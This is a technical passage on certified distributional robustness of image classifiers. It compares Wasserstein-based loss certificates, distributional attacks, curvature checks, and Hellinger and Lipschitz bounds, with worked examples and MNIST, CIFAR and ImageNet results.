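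The error rate reaches this limit only if every wrong answer is barely wrong and every right answer is certain. If the network instead gives the correct label a probability of 1% whenever it errs, each error has a loss of about 4.6, and an average loss of 0.1 allows an error rate of at most about 2.2%. The loss can also be high without any errors. With ten classes, a network that always gives 11% to the correct label and just under 10% to each of the others makes no errors but has a loss of about 2.2.

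The bound of 14.4% doesn't identify any particular input as safe. In a dataset with ten equally common classes, it even allows the network to get every image of one class wrong. The separate surrogate losses are more informative than their average. If an image has surrogate loss $\phi_i$, every perturbed version within distance $r$ has a loss of at most $\phi_i+\gamma r^2$. As long as this is below $\ln 2$, the network's answer is correct, so the image has its own certified radius, a distance within which the prediction provably cannot change:

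$$r_i=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 2-\phi_i}{\gamma}}.$$

With $\gamma=2$ and a surrogate loss of 0.1, the radius is about 0.54. An image whose surrogate loss is $\ln 2$ or more gets no radius.

In 2023, Bai and colleagues proposed a sharper conversion based on the network's own losses. Let $W$ be the average loss on the images it misclassifies and $C$ the average on the images it classifies correctly, both before any attack. They estimate that the drop in accuracy is at most the rise in the worst average loss divided by $W-C$. With $W=2$ and $C=0.05$, a rise of 0.1 corresponds to a drop of at most about 5 percentage points.

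The estimate is valid only in the limit of small budgets, and it assumes that attacks rarely succeed. An adversary who stops just past the decision boundary causes errors with a loss far below 2, and so can cause more errors for the same rise in average loss. For some networks, at a pointwise budget of 8/255 in the maximum norm, the estimated lower bound on accuracy exceeded the accuracy measured under attack. The conversion with $\ln 2$ is cruder but holds at every budget.

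### An adversary who attacks where errors are cheap

Suppose a classifier gets ten images right. The nearest misclassified input is 0.5 away for two of them and 2 away for the other eight. A pointwise adversary with a radius of 1 can cause errors on only the first two, for an error rate of 20%.

A distributional adversary limited to an average squared distance of 1 can use a total of 10 across the ten images. Causing errors on the two vulnerable images takes 0.25 each, or 0.5 together. The remaining 9.5 is enough for errors on 2.375 more images at 4 each, so the error rate is 43.75%. The fraction of an image means that the adversary attacks that image only 37.5% of the time. If the adversary had to attack each image always or never, the error rate would still be 40%.

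Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, show that finding the worst error rate is a fractional knapsack problem. In this classic problem, someone fills a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable goods and may cut items into pieces. Let $p_i$ be the probability of image $i$, $d_i$ the transport cost of moving it to the nearest misclassified input, and $v_i$ the amount of probability the adversary moves there. The worst error rate is

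$$\max_v\ \sum_i v_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i d_iv_i\le\rho,\qquad 0\le v_i\le p_i.$$

Each unit of misclassified probability adds the same amount to the error rate, whichever image it comes from. The adversary's best strategy is therefore to start with the images that need the smallest change to be misclassified and continue in that order until the budget runs out. Images that the classifier already gets wrong use none of the budget and count in full towards the error rate.

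The duality theorem gives the same answer. For the error count, the formula becomes

$$\inf_{\gamma>0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\sum_i p_i\max(0,\,1-\gamma d_i)\Big\}.$$

In the example, the best penalty is $\gamma=0.25$. At this value, the loss the adversary gains by changing an image that needs a larger perturbation exactly equals the penalty for changing it. The two terms are then 0.25 and $0.2\times0.9375=0.1875$, which sum to 0.4375.

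Any positive average budget $\rho$ allows errors if the adversary can move any image to a misclassified input at a finite cost. The worst error rate is the existing error rate plus $\rho/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the lowest such cost among the correctly classified images, until the adversary has moved all the probability mass of the image with that cost. With a budget of 0.01, the worst error rate in the example is 4%, whereas a pointwise adversary with the corresponding radius of 0.1 causes no errors.

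The distributional error rate also depends on how close the vulnerable images are to an error. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that the worst error rate is at most $\alpha$ exactly when the share $\alpha$ of the data closest to misclassification has an average cost of at least $\rho/\alpha$. In finance, this kind of average over the worst cases is called conditional value-at-risk. If the two vulnerable images were 0.9 away from an error instead of 0.5, the pointwise error rate at radius 1 would stay at 20%, but the distributional one would fall from 43.75% to about 41%.

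This sensitivity can be useful in training. Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that, on a finite dataset, minimising the worst error rate at a small enough budget first selects the classifiers with the fewest errors, and then the one among them that keeps the correctly classified points farthest from an error. Minimising the pointwise error rate at a small radius ensures only that these points are at least that radius from an error. For linear classifiers, a formula gives the distances, and the training problem becomes a penalty on the weights plus a "ramp" loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and falls to 0 as the margin grows. The problem is not convex, but ordinary descent methods appeared to find the best solution in Ho-Nguyen and Wright's tests.

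For a deep network, the distances $d_i$ are hard to compute, but they can be bounded. An attack that finds a misclassified input gives an upper bound on the distance, and solving the knapsack problem with these upper bounds gives an error rate that the adversary can reach. Certified radii are lower bounds on the distances, and solving the same problem with them gives a proven upper limit on the error rate.

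### When one guarantee implies the other

A distributional guarantee also limits the share of images that a pointwise adversary with radius $\sqrt\rho$ can flip, since such an attack always fits within the average budget. A pointwise guarantee at that radius does not similarly limit a distributional adversary. If all ten images were 1.01 away from an error, a pointwise adversary with radius 1 could not cause any errors, but a distributional adversary with an average squared budget of 1 could cause an error rate of $1/1.01^2\approx98\%$.

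A pointwise guarantee at a larger radius $R$ does give some protection against the distributional adversary, whose budget allows it to move at most a fraction $\rho/R^2$ of the data by $R$ or more. The pointwise guarantee covers the rest. The distributional error rate is at most the pointwise error rate for moves shorter than $R$, plus $\rho/R^2$. In the original example with $R=2$, this bound is $20\%+25\%=45\%$, close to the true rate of 43.75%.

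The gap between the two adversaries depends on the order $p$ of the Wasserstein distance. A bound on this distance limits the average $p$-th power of the distances. The table gives the worst error rate for the original ten images at a radius of 1.

| Order $p$ | Cost of moving an image by 2 | Worst error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 65% |
| 2 | 4 | 43.75% |
| 4 | 16 | 26.2% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20.1% |
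| ∞ | not allowed | 20% |

The total allowance for ten images is 10 at every finite order. As $p$ grows, moves longer than 1 use so much of it that shortening other moves no longer makes room for them. At infinite order, the distance is the length of the longest move, so the adversary cannot move one image farther by moving others less.

Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, prove that the infinite-order adversary and the pointwise adversary cause the same average loss, even if the pointwise adversary can choose perturbations at random. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) contains a short proof for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values, as the error count does.

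The proof has two parts. Any pointwise attack with radius $\varepsilon$ moves each image by at most $\varepsilon$, so the infinite-order adversary could also have chosen the resulting distribution. Conversely, any distribution within infinite-order distance $\varepsilon$ can be reached by a transport plan in which essentially every move is at most $\varepsilon$ long, and the pointwise adversary could make each of those moves. Splitting an image's probability among several destinations doesn't help the infinite-order adversary, because none of them has a higher loss than the worst point within the radius.

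### Ranking models by loss and by errors

The conversion with $\ln 2$ limits the number of errors, but the model with the lower loss may still make more of them. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, study when this can happen. The paper's 2026 revision, which no longer contains the first version's certificate based on Lipschitz constants, identifies the only losses that always rank models correctly. The worst average loss puts models in the same order as the worst error rate, for every finite dataset, every positive budget and every pair of models, exactly when the loss has the form

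$$\ell=a\cdot\mathbf 1\{\text{wrong answer}\}+b_y,\qquad a>0.$$

This is the error count multiplied by a constant, plus an amount $b_y$ that may depend on the true label. Adding $b_y$ does not change the ranking because the adversary cannot change labels. The result holds for Wasserstein distances of every order, so it also covers the pointwise adversary.

Cross-entropy fails the condition because it varies among correct answers, depending on how much probability the model gives the correct label. Suppose model A gives the correct label a probability of 99% on 95 images and 40% on five others, which it misclassifies. Model B gives the correct label 60% on all 100 images and makes no errors. The average cross-entropy is about 0.055 for A and 0.51 for B, so ranking by loss favours A, even though it makes more errors.

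The proof uses similar comparisons to rule out losses that treat two wrong answers differently or penalise errors on one label more than errors on another. To include an adversary, it places the data points far apart and gives each model constant scores in a wide region around each point. An adversary whose budget is small compared with these regions can then change very little.

For cross-entropy and several other common losses, the reversal can be almost total. Le and colleagues construct examples in which a model with a worst error rate as close to 100% as desired has a lower worst-case loss than a model that no permitted attack can fool. Here is a version with two classes, one image and squared distance as the cost:

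- Model A is almost certain of the correct label everywhere except at one point, slightly farther from the image than $\sqrt\rho$. There it gives each label 50%, which counts as an error. The adversary can afford to move 99% of the image's probability to this point. The worst error rate is 99%, and the worst average loss is about $0.99\times0.693=0.686$.
- Model B gives the correct label 50.1% everywhere. Its worst error rate is 0%, but its loss is always about 0.691.

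The certified bound holds for both models. Dividing their losses by $\ln 2$ gives upper limits of about 99% and 99.7% on their error rates, which are actually 99% and 0%. Such an extreme reversal requires a worst-case loss close to or above $\ln 2$, where the certificate hardly limits errors. A model with a certified loss of 0.1 still has an error rate of at most 14.4%.

The theorem undermines the use of certified loss to choose between models and means that lowering the robust loss in training need not lower the number of errors. Another smooth loss would not solve the problem, because the error count jumps at the decision boundary and no smooth loss has the required form. But the search of Sinha and colleagues depends on smoothness. A steeper smooth loss can follow the error count more closely, but it needs a higher penalty, which tends to reduce the perturbation size at which the certificate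 is tight.

Le and colleagues also found a reversal among trained networks when they compared a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with eight others, using their own attack to estimate the worst case. One of the eight had higher accuracy under attack than the ResNet-18 but also higher cross-entropy, at every order they tested. They also ran a separate demonstration in which, for each pair of networks, they chose an image that one network got wrong with a low loss and the other got right with a higher loss. Because they chose the images to produce a reversal, this demonstration does not show how often reversals occur in practice.

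### Attacks that maximise errors

The difference between loss and errors also affects attacks. Bai and colleagues noted in 2023 that even researchers who trained networks against distributional adversaries had tested them only with pointwise attacks. Bai and colleagues then built a distributional attack and ran it on leading networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models for CIFAR-10. The attack used a Wasserstein distance of order 2 and a budget of 8/255 in the maximum norm.

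In theory, the distributional adversary is at least as strong as the pointwise one, but the networks kept an average accuracy of 61.32% when the distributional attack maximised cross-entropy, compared with 57.66% under the pointwise AutoAttack. An attack can increase cross-entropy by raising the loss on images that are already misclassified, which uses up budget without adding errors. When Bai and colleagues switched to a loss that is zero for every misclassified image, the average accuracy fell to 45.46%. With Euclidean distance and a budget of 0.5, accuracy was 75.78% under AutoAttack and 61.69% under the distributional attack with the new loss.

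Le and colleagues go further by searching for errors first and allocating the budget afterwards. For each correctly classified image, their search selects the few highest-scoring labels after the correct one. It follows the gradient towards each of these labels for up to 16 steps, each a quarter of the nominal radius long. If the path crosses into an error, the search bisects the last step eight times to locate the crossing more precisely, and it keeps the closest error found. A linear program then determines how much probability to move from each image to its candidates. For the error count with one candidate per image, this is the knapsack problem again.

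The next table shows results for one ResNet-18 on each of three datasets. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small images, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The radius in the maximum norm is 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. The last two columns use order 2.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack (pointwise) | Attack of Bai and colleagues | Attack of Le and colleagues |
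|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 46.71% | 25.19% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.45% | 27.68% | 14.52% | 4.09% |
| ImageNet | 52.92% | 25.26% | 15.26% | 2.65% |

Much of the improvement on CIFAR-10 comes from allocating the budget better. Le and colleagues kept the earlier attack as the search method but ran it at two radii, refined the errors it found and optimised the weights, which lowered accuracy from 46.71% to 31.42%. Their own search lowered it by another six points. Across all 18 networks they tested, no other search method gave a lower accuracy than theirs at order 2. Even the strongest CIFAR-10 network fell from a clean accuracy of 93.68% to 42.57%, compared with 73.82% under the best pointwise attack they ran on it.

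As with any attack, these accuracies are only upper limits. They don't contradict the networks' pointwise results, because the search can move an image by up to four times the nominal radius. The attacks also don't test the kind of certificate Sinha and colleagues compute, because these networks don't have one.

Le and colleagues' search has no such advantage against a pointwise adversary. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, accuracy under their search was 58.54%, three points higher than under AutoAttack, although the search took 4 minutes and AutoAttack took 104.

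## How large a perturbation the guarantee covers

To compute each adversarial perturbation exactly, Sinha and colleagues' method needs a penalty high enough to make the search for it concave. A penalty that high keeps the perturbed images close to the originals.

With squared Euclidean distance as the transport cost, the adversary stops where the pull of the penalty balances the slope of the loss. If the loss gradient is never longer than $G$, and $2\gamma>L$ so that concavity is certain, then

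$$\|z^\star-z_0\|_2=\frac{\|\nabla_z\ell(\theta;z^\star)\|_2}{2\gamma}\ \le\ \frac{G}{2\gamma}\ <\ \frac GL.$$

This limit follows from the conditions Sinha and colleagues set. Confining the pixels to their normal range can only shorten the move. Since the limit holds for every image, it also holds for the root-mean-square distance $\sqrt{\hat\rho}$.

Multiplying the loss by a constant changes $G$ and $L$ by the same factor, so the limit stays the same. Making the network respond twice as abruptly to its input doubles $G$ but quadruples $L$, which halves the limit.

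For a loss that stays between 0 and $M$, the limit depends only on $M$ and $L$. At a point where the gradient has length $G$, a step of length $G/L$ uphill raises the loss by at least $G^2/(2L)$, and a step of the same length downhill lowers it by at least as much. The loss at both points must lie between 0 and $M$, so $G^2/L\le M$ and the displacement is below $\sqrt{M/L}$. Tripling the distance an exact adversary can cover therefore requires a network with about a ninth of the curvature.

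The computed value $\gamma\rho+\bar\phi_\gamma$ is a proven bound only when the penalty $\gamma$ is above $L/2$. The bound then remains valid at budgets $\rho$ far larger than $\hat\rho$, but becomes loose.

### A ceiling on certified radii

These distances are short compared with the distance to an error, as a two-class model illustrates. Let $t$ be an input's position relative to the decision boundary, negative on the correct side, and let the loss be $\ln(1+e^{at})$. This is the cross-entropy of a model whose confidence changes more abruptly at the boundary when $a$ is larger. The slope of the loss is at most $a$ and $L=a^2/4$, so no exact adversary can move an input by $4/a$ or more.

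At $\gamma=L/2$, the lowest penalty that keeps the search concave, the adversary moves an input that starts $2/a$ from the boundary exactly onto it. At that starting point, the model gives the correct label a probability of 88%. If the probability is higher, the exact search in this model stops before the boundary and the answer stays correct.

The certificate can still rule out errors beyond the adversary's stopping point, because it bounds the loss at every distance. But the radius it can certify for a single image, $r_i=\sqrt{(\ln 2-\phi_i)/\gamma}$, has a ceiling of its own. Cross-entropy is never negative, so neither is the surrogate loss $\phi_i$, and

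$$r_i\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{\gamma}}\ <\ \sqrt{\frac{2\ln 2}{L}}\ \approx\ \frac{1.18}{\sqrt L}.$$

In the two-class model this ceiling is about $2.35/a$. An input that the model classifies with 99% confidence is $4.6/a$ from the boundary, but its certified radius is only $2.34/a$. At 99.99% confidence the distance to the boundary doubles to $9.2/a$, but the certified radius barely changes because it is already close to the ceiling.

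### The MNIST experiments

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on MNIST using a network of three convolutional layers, with 8 by 8, 6 by 6 and 5 by 5 filters, followed by a fully connected layer. All the hidden units are ELUs. With pixels between 0 and 1, the training images have a mean Euclidean norm of 9.21. The penalty was 0.04 times this norm, or about 0.368. At that penalty, the adversary moves an image by about 1.36 times the length of the loss gradient at the perturbed image.

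The paper marks the resulting radius $\sqrt{\hat\rho}$ with a vertical bar in its plots but does not give its value. If the loss is cross-entropy, the penalty alone gives a ceiling on the useful radius. Since the surrogate loss is at least zero, the certified average loss at budget $\rho$ is at least $0.368\rho$. Dividing this by $\ln 2$ gives the lowest upper bound on the error rate that the certificate could establish, even if the surrogate loss were zero. The table shows this bound next to the change in each of the 784 pixels when the perturbation is spread evenly.

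| Euclidean radius $\sqrt\rho$ | Change per pixel | Lowest provable limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.009 | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 13% |
| 1 | 0.036 | 53% |
| 1.37 | 0.049 | 100% |

A Euclidean change of 1 spread evenly over the image shifts each pixel by about 9 of the 255 steps between black and white. At a radius of 1.37, about 15% of the mean image norm, the average-loss certificate no longer rules out any errors.

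Certified radii for individual images can be more useful than the average-loss certificate. An image with a surrogate loss of 0.05 has a certified radius of about 1.32. If every image had this loss, a pointwise adversary with a radius of 1.3 could cause no errors, but the average-loss certificate would allow an error rate of 60% at a radius of 1. Sinha and colleagues plot the average bound and do not report radii for individual images.

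They compared WRM with ordinary training and three kinds of adversarial training: the fast gradient method, its repeated version and projected gradient descent. All three used Euclidean distance and a radius matched to WRM's. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on unaltered test images, so this amount of robustness reduced accuracy only slightly.

Under projected-gradient attacks with Euclidean distance, all the adversarially trained networks made fewer errors than the ordinary one, and WRM made the fewest. WRM also did best under attacks in the maximum norm, although its training used only Euclidean distance. The pattern was the same under the weaker fast-gradient attacks and their iterative version. The iterative attacks took 15 steps, so a longer or more varied attack might have found more errors.

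Sinha and colleagues also measured how far a penalised adversary moves the test images for each network. The average transport costs differed by orders of magnitude, and WRM had the lowest at nearly every penalty. The displacement is proportional to the gradient of the loss, so WRM's low cost shows that it had flattened the loss near the data. The researchers also increased the perturbation of a handwritten 8 until each network misclassified it. The network trained with repeated fast-gradient steps classified it as a 2, the projected-gradient network as a 0 and the others as a 3. The researchers judged WRM's mistakes on this and other digits to be consistently reasonable to the human eye.

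In another test, Sinha and colleagues kept the attacker's penalty fixed and varied the one used in training. Errors rose only gradually when the attacker had a larger budget than the network had trained for. Lowering the training penalty improved robustness, but by less and less. They consider these diminishing gains consistent with the theory, because the search for the worst perturbation becomes unreliable at low penalties.

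Sinha and colleagues then halved the main experiment's penalty to 0.02 times the mean norm, or about 0.184. The ceiling on the certified radius would rise from 1.37 to 1.94, but the search was no longer strongly concave for over 10% of the data. They say they "no longer have guarantees of performance" at this setting. The differences between the training methods also became harder to see.

### What the curvature check establishes

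Sinha and colleagues propose an approximate concavity check that uses the second derivatives of the loss only at the images. With squared distance as the transport cost, an image passes if the loss's largest upward curvature there is below $2\gamma$, which is about 0.74 in the main experiment. At the higher penalty, 98% of the training images passed.

Inputs pass the check most easily where the network is most confident, because the loss is nearly flat there. In the two-class model with $a=1$, an input at $t=-6$ has a 99.75% probability of the correct label. The curvature there is about 0.0025, so the input passes the check even at a penalty of 0.03. An ascent from that point moves about 0.04 and returns a surrogate loss of 0.0025. But the penalised loss is about 2.33 farther out, at $t\approx10.7$, so the true surrogate loss is almost a thousand times the computed one, and no check at the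 data point alone can detect the difference.

In this example, the penalty must be at least 0.125 to guarantee concavity, because the curvature peaks at the decision boundary. Training moves most images away from the boundary and into flat regions, so a high pass rate partly reflects successful training and is weak evidence about the curvature an adversary would encounter when perturbing an image towards misclassification.

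If the loss lies between 0 and $M$, a strict check only has to bound the curvature within a distance $\sqrt{M/\gamma}$ of each image, because moving an image farther incurs a penalty greater than any possible gain. This distance is about 1.65 for a loss with a maximum of 1 and the penalty used in the main experiment. Checking second derivatives at a few more points along the way would not bound the curvature throughout that region.

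The 98% figure makes it plausible that the search worked well for most images, and the attack results are consistent with this. Without a bound on the curvature between the data points, the plotted MNIST certificate is an estimate of a proven bound.

### Attacks in the maximum norm

The Euclidean certificate also covers attacks in the maximum norm, but only small ones. An attacker who can change each of 784 pixels by up to $\varepsilon$ can reach a Euclidean distance of $28\varepsilon$, so covering this attacker requires a budget of $784\varepsilon^2$. The ceiling of 1.37 on Euclidean distance therefore limits $\varepsilon$ to 0.049. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the budget is 7.84 and the certified average loss is at least 2.89, about four times the value at which the certificate stops limiting errors.

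Using the squared maximum norm as the transport cost would match the attack better, but then no penalty guarantees concavity, because the cost depends only on the pixel or pixels that have changed the most. Ordinary gradient ascent also becomes slow for the same reason. In their heuristic for this cost, Sinha and colleagues therefore alternate between two operations. They take a gradient step that increases the loss, then cut back all changes larger than a common level $\beta$. If $v_i$ is the size of the change to pixel $i$ after the gradient step and $\lambda$ is the step size, $\beta$ solves

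$$\sum_i\max(v_i-\beta,\,0)=2\gamma\lambda\beta.$$

For three pixels with changes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 and $2\gamma\lambda=1$, the solution is $\beta\approx0.267$. The first two changes shrink to 0.267 and the third stays at 0.1. Sorting the changes makes $\beta$ quick to compute, and capping the changes at $\beta$ solves a small optimisation problem exactly. The full search is still a heuristic because the loss may have several peaks.

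Ordinary WRM and networks trained against maximum-norm attacks use different kinds of perturbation budget. To compare them, Sinha and colleagues set the maximum-norm budget $\varepsilon$ to the average maximum-norm size of WRM's perturbations. At a small training budget, WRM matched the other methods. At a large one, it did better on unaltered images and against imperceptible attacks in both norms, but worse against large attacks, especially in the maximum norm. The trends were similar when WRM was trained with the heuristic for the maximum norm.

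The conversion probably explains part of the weakness against large attacks. Sinha and colleagues note that Euclidean adversaries tend to concentrate their changes on a subset of the pixels, so the perturbations are relatively large in the maximum norm. Suppose WRM's adversary spreads a Euclidean change of 1 evenly over 25 pixels, changing each by 0.2. A competing network then trains with $\varepsilon=0.2$ on every pixel, which allows Euclidean changes of up to 5.6. It therefore trains on much larger perturbations than WRM does, and they are of the same kind as the attack. Because WRM's penalty is low in this setting, its search may also have missed the worst perturbations.

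### How the authors describe the limits

WRM is only a heuristic for large perturbation budgets, and Sinha and colleagues describe efficiently training certifiably secure systems at those budgets as an open problem. They add that large maximum-norm attacks can make an image unrecognisable to people, whereas an attack with a limit on the sum of all pixel changes can concentrate on a critical region. They think research on large perturbations may have to move beyond the maximum norm.

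Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) narrowed their claim between versions of their paper. In the abstract of the October 2017 version, *Certifiable Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, they wrote that they "match or outperform heuristic approaches on supervised and reinforcement learning tasks". In the abstract of the ICLR 2018 version, whose title begins with "Certifying Some Distributional Robustness", they limited the comparison to "imperceptible perturbations".

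The introduction changed similarly. In the 2017 version, Sinha and colleagues described their experimental results as holding "even for non-smooth losses". The later version omits this phrase and adds the restriction to small to moderate amounts of robustness.

### Bounding the curvature of a whole network

A bound on $L$ for the whole network makes spot checks unnecessary. Sinha and colleagues derived such a bound. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022) applied it to small networks in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* and compared the resulting certificate with their own.

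The bound uses the norm of each layer's weight matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any input. For a network with $n$ layers of ELU units, let $\alpha_j$ be the product of the norms of the first $j$ layers. The output then changes at most $\alpha_n$ times as fast as the input, and the rate of change itself varies by at most

$$\beta_n=\alpha_n\,(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\dots+\alpha_n)$$

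per unit of distance. Each term in the sum comes from the bend in one layer's units, magnified by the layers around it. As the loss, Weber and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the predicted probabilities with the correct label and lies between 0 and 1. For two classes they obtained

$$L\le0.315\,\beta_n+0.5\,\alpha_n^2.$$

The lowest penalty that ensures concavity is $\gamma=L/2$, so by this formula the certified loss is at least $\tfrac L2\rho$. It reaches 1, the highest possible loss, at a Euclidean radius of $\sqrt{2/L}$ or earlier, and the certificate is then useless. The table gives this radius for networks in which every layer has the same norm.

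| Layers | Norm of each layer | Bound on $L$ | Radius at which the certificate is useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.44 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.65 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 2 | 67 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.2 million | 0.0013 |

Adding layers reduces the certified radius little if no layer stretches its input. If each layer can double distances, the bound on the curvature multiplies these factors together, and the certified radius of a deep network is close to zero. The true curvature may be far lower than the bound, because an input rarely undergoes the maximum stretch in every layer. A general formula can't account for this without more information about the network.

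Weber and colleagues ran their comparison on two classes of points in the plane, normally distributed with unit variance around $(2,0)$ and $(-2,0)$. They shifted every point by the same vector $\delta$ and certified the loss on the shifted data. The basic network had two hidden layers, the first with four ELU units and the second with two, and used spectral normalisation, which controls the norm of each layer. They then varied the width of networks with two hidden layers and the depth of networks with four units per layer.

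For very small shifts, every certificate was close to the ordinary loss. As the shift grows, the certificate of Sinha and colleagues "quickly becomes vacuous", and it was looser for larger networks. Weber and colleagues show the values only as curves, but the formula indicates the scale. With three weight matrices of norm 1, the certificate is useless by the time the shift reaches 1.18. If the points move that far to the right, a vertical boundary midway between the classes still classifies about 90% of them correctly, down from 98%.

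The comparison put the method of Sinha and colleagues at an unnecessary disadvantage. Weber and colleagues required $\gamma\ge L$, but $\gamma\ge L/2$ is enough for squared distance, so their bound may have been up to twice as steep as necessary at large shifts. Their test also moved every point in the same way, while the certificate covers any movement of the points with the same average squared distance, including far more damaging ones. Even with half the slope, the certificate would become useless after a shift only about 40% longer.

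### A certificate that ignores smoothness

The competing certificate from Weber and colleagues measures the change in the data by Hellinger distance, an $f$-divergence that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For densities $p$ and $q$, it is

$$H(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\int\big(\sqrt{p(z)}-\sqrt{q(z)}\big)^2\,dz}.$$

The square root of a density acts as a vector of length 1, because the density integrates to 1. Two distributions at Hellinger distance $h$ therefore correspond to two unit vectors at an angle $\theta$, with $\cos\theta=1-h^2$. A classifier's error rate $e$ also corresponds to an angle. It is the squared sine of the angle between the distribution's vector and the set of vectors that put all their probability on correctly classified inputs. Moving to the new distribution can increase this angle by at most $\theta$, so the new error rate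 $e'$ satisfies

$$e'\le\sin^2\!\big(\arcsin\sqrt e+\arccos(1-h^2)\big),$$

as long as the two angles add up to at most 90 degrees. Weber and colleagues state the bound in an equivalent algebraic form and prove it by a different route, from the fact that a matrix of inner products cannot have a negative determinant. They also prove a version for any loss between 0 and $M$, which needs only the mean and variance of the loss on the original data.

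This certificate does not require gradients, smoothness or access to the weights, so Weber and colleagues could apply it to language models and to EfficientNet-B7, a large image network, on ImageNet. In the comparison on synthetic data, the size of the network had almost no effect on the certificate.

For the two classes of points, a shift of length $\|\delta\|_2$ corresponds to a Hellinger distance of $\sqrt{1-e^{-\|\delta\|_2^2/8}}$. The vertical boundary has an error rate of 2.3% on the original data. For a shift of length 1, the Hellinger certificate guarantees an error rate of at most 36%, while a shift to the right raises it to 8%. For a shift of length 2, the bound is 77% and the actual rate is 25%. The certificate is loose, but it still gives a bound below 100% at distances where the smoothness-based certificate does not.

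Weber and colleagues present their certificate as a guarantee against drift in the data. It can cover changes in class frequencies, which a transport cost with fixed labels excludes. If one of ten equally common digits becomes twice as common, the other nine become equally less common, and the distribution of images within each class stays the same, the Hellinger distance between the old and new data is about 0.10. A classifier with an error rate of 1% on the old data is then guaranteed an error rate below 6% on the new data.

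Like a guarantee based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the certificate gives no protection against an attacker who slightly changes every image in a fixed test set, because the Hellinger distance between the original and changed sets is 1 however small the changes are. The shifted points in the plane avoid this problem because each class has a smooth distribution that still largely overlaps with the original after a small shift. For photographs, nobody knows the underlying density well enough to convert a change in pixels into a Hellinger distance.

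## Certificates from slopes and growth rates

Sinha and colleagues' certificate requires a search around every example and a penalty high enough to make that search reliable. Other certificates for Wasserstein balls replace the search with a bound on how fast the loss can vary as the input changes.

### The Lipschitz certificate

Suppose that moving an input by one unit of distance changes the loss by at most $\Lambda$, the Lipschitz constant of the loss:

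$$|\ell(z)-\ell(z_0)|\le\Lambda\,d(z,z_0).$$

Let $P$ be any distribution within first-order Wasserstein distance $r$ of the data distribution $Q$. The cheapest plan $\pi$ for turning $Q$ into $P$ then moves probability by an average distance of at most $r$, so

$$\mathbb E_P[\ell]-\mathbb E_Q[\ell]=\mathbb E_\pi[\ell(z)-\ell(z_0)]\le\Lambda\,\mathbb E_\pi[d(z,z_0)]\le\Lambda r.$$

The worst average loss is therefore at most the ordinary average loss plus $\Lambda r$. With an average loss of 0.05, a Lipschitz constant of 2 and a radius of 0.1, the bound is 0.25. If the loss is cross-entropy, the error rate is then at most 36%. An average distance is never larger than the corresponding root-mean-square or maximum distance, so the same bound holds for Wasserstein distances of every order and for the pointwise adversary.

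For a convex loss on an unbounded input space, Kuhn and colleagues show that no smaller bound is valid at first order. Their adversary moves a small fraction $q$ of the probability by the long distance $r/q$, in a direction where the loss increases at almost the rate $\Lambda$. As $q$ shrinks, the average loss approaches the bound.

The earlier two-class model, with loss $\ln(1+e^t)$, shows how much the certificate's tightness depends on these long moves. The loss has Lipschitz constant 1. An input at $t=-4.6$, which the model classifies with 99% confidence, has a loss of 0.01, so the certificate at radius 0.5 is 0.51. A first-order adversary who moves 0.1% of the probability by 500 reaches an average loss of 0.505. With the same radius, a second-order adversary can reach only about 0.024, and a pointwise adversary 0.016. The certificate is valid against all three, but it is more than twenty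 times the worst loss that either of the last two can cause. No MNIST image can move by more than 28, so for images even the first-order bound is usually loose.

Certified radii for single inputs are larger if the Lipschitz bound applies to the model's scores instead of its loss. In the two-class model, the correct label's score leads by 4.6 and the lead shrinks by at most 1 per unit of distance, so the certified radius is 4.6, the exact distance to the boundary. A Lipschitz bound on the loss certifies a radius of 0.68, where the bound reaches $\ln 2$, the loss at the boundary. The smoothness-based certificate of Sinha and colleagues gives 2.34 for this input.

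### Lipschitz constants of deep networks

A network applies its layers one after another, so the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. In Euclidean distance, the constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, ReLU and ELU units have a constant of 1, and cross-entropy contributes a factor of $\sqrt2$. The calculation takes one matrix norm per layer and needs data only for the average loss. The result is a true upper bound, even if the network is not smooth.

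The product of the layers' norms is exact only if each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layers have stretched most. Suppose one linear layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has norm 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. Ten such pairs also leave the input unchanged, but their product is about a million.

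ReLU units are another source of slack. The network $\max(x,0)-\max(-x,0)$ equals $x$, so its true Lipschitz constant is 1. Both of its weight matrices have norm $\sqrt2$, so the product of the norms is 2. This product treats both units as active, although at most one is active at any input.

In the first version of their paper, from October 2025, Le and colleagues removed this slack for ReLU networks. Once the set of active units is known, a ReLU network is a linear function plus a constant. Write $J_D$ for its matrix of slopes under the activation pattern $D$. For cross-entropy and Euclidean distance, their constant is

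$$\Lambda=\sqrt2\,\max_D\|J_D\|,$$

where $D$ runs over the patterns that occur for some input. The formula multiplies the matrices before taking the norm, so for both of the preceding examples it gives a network constant of 1.

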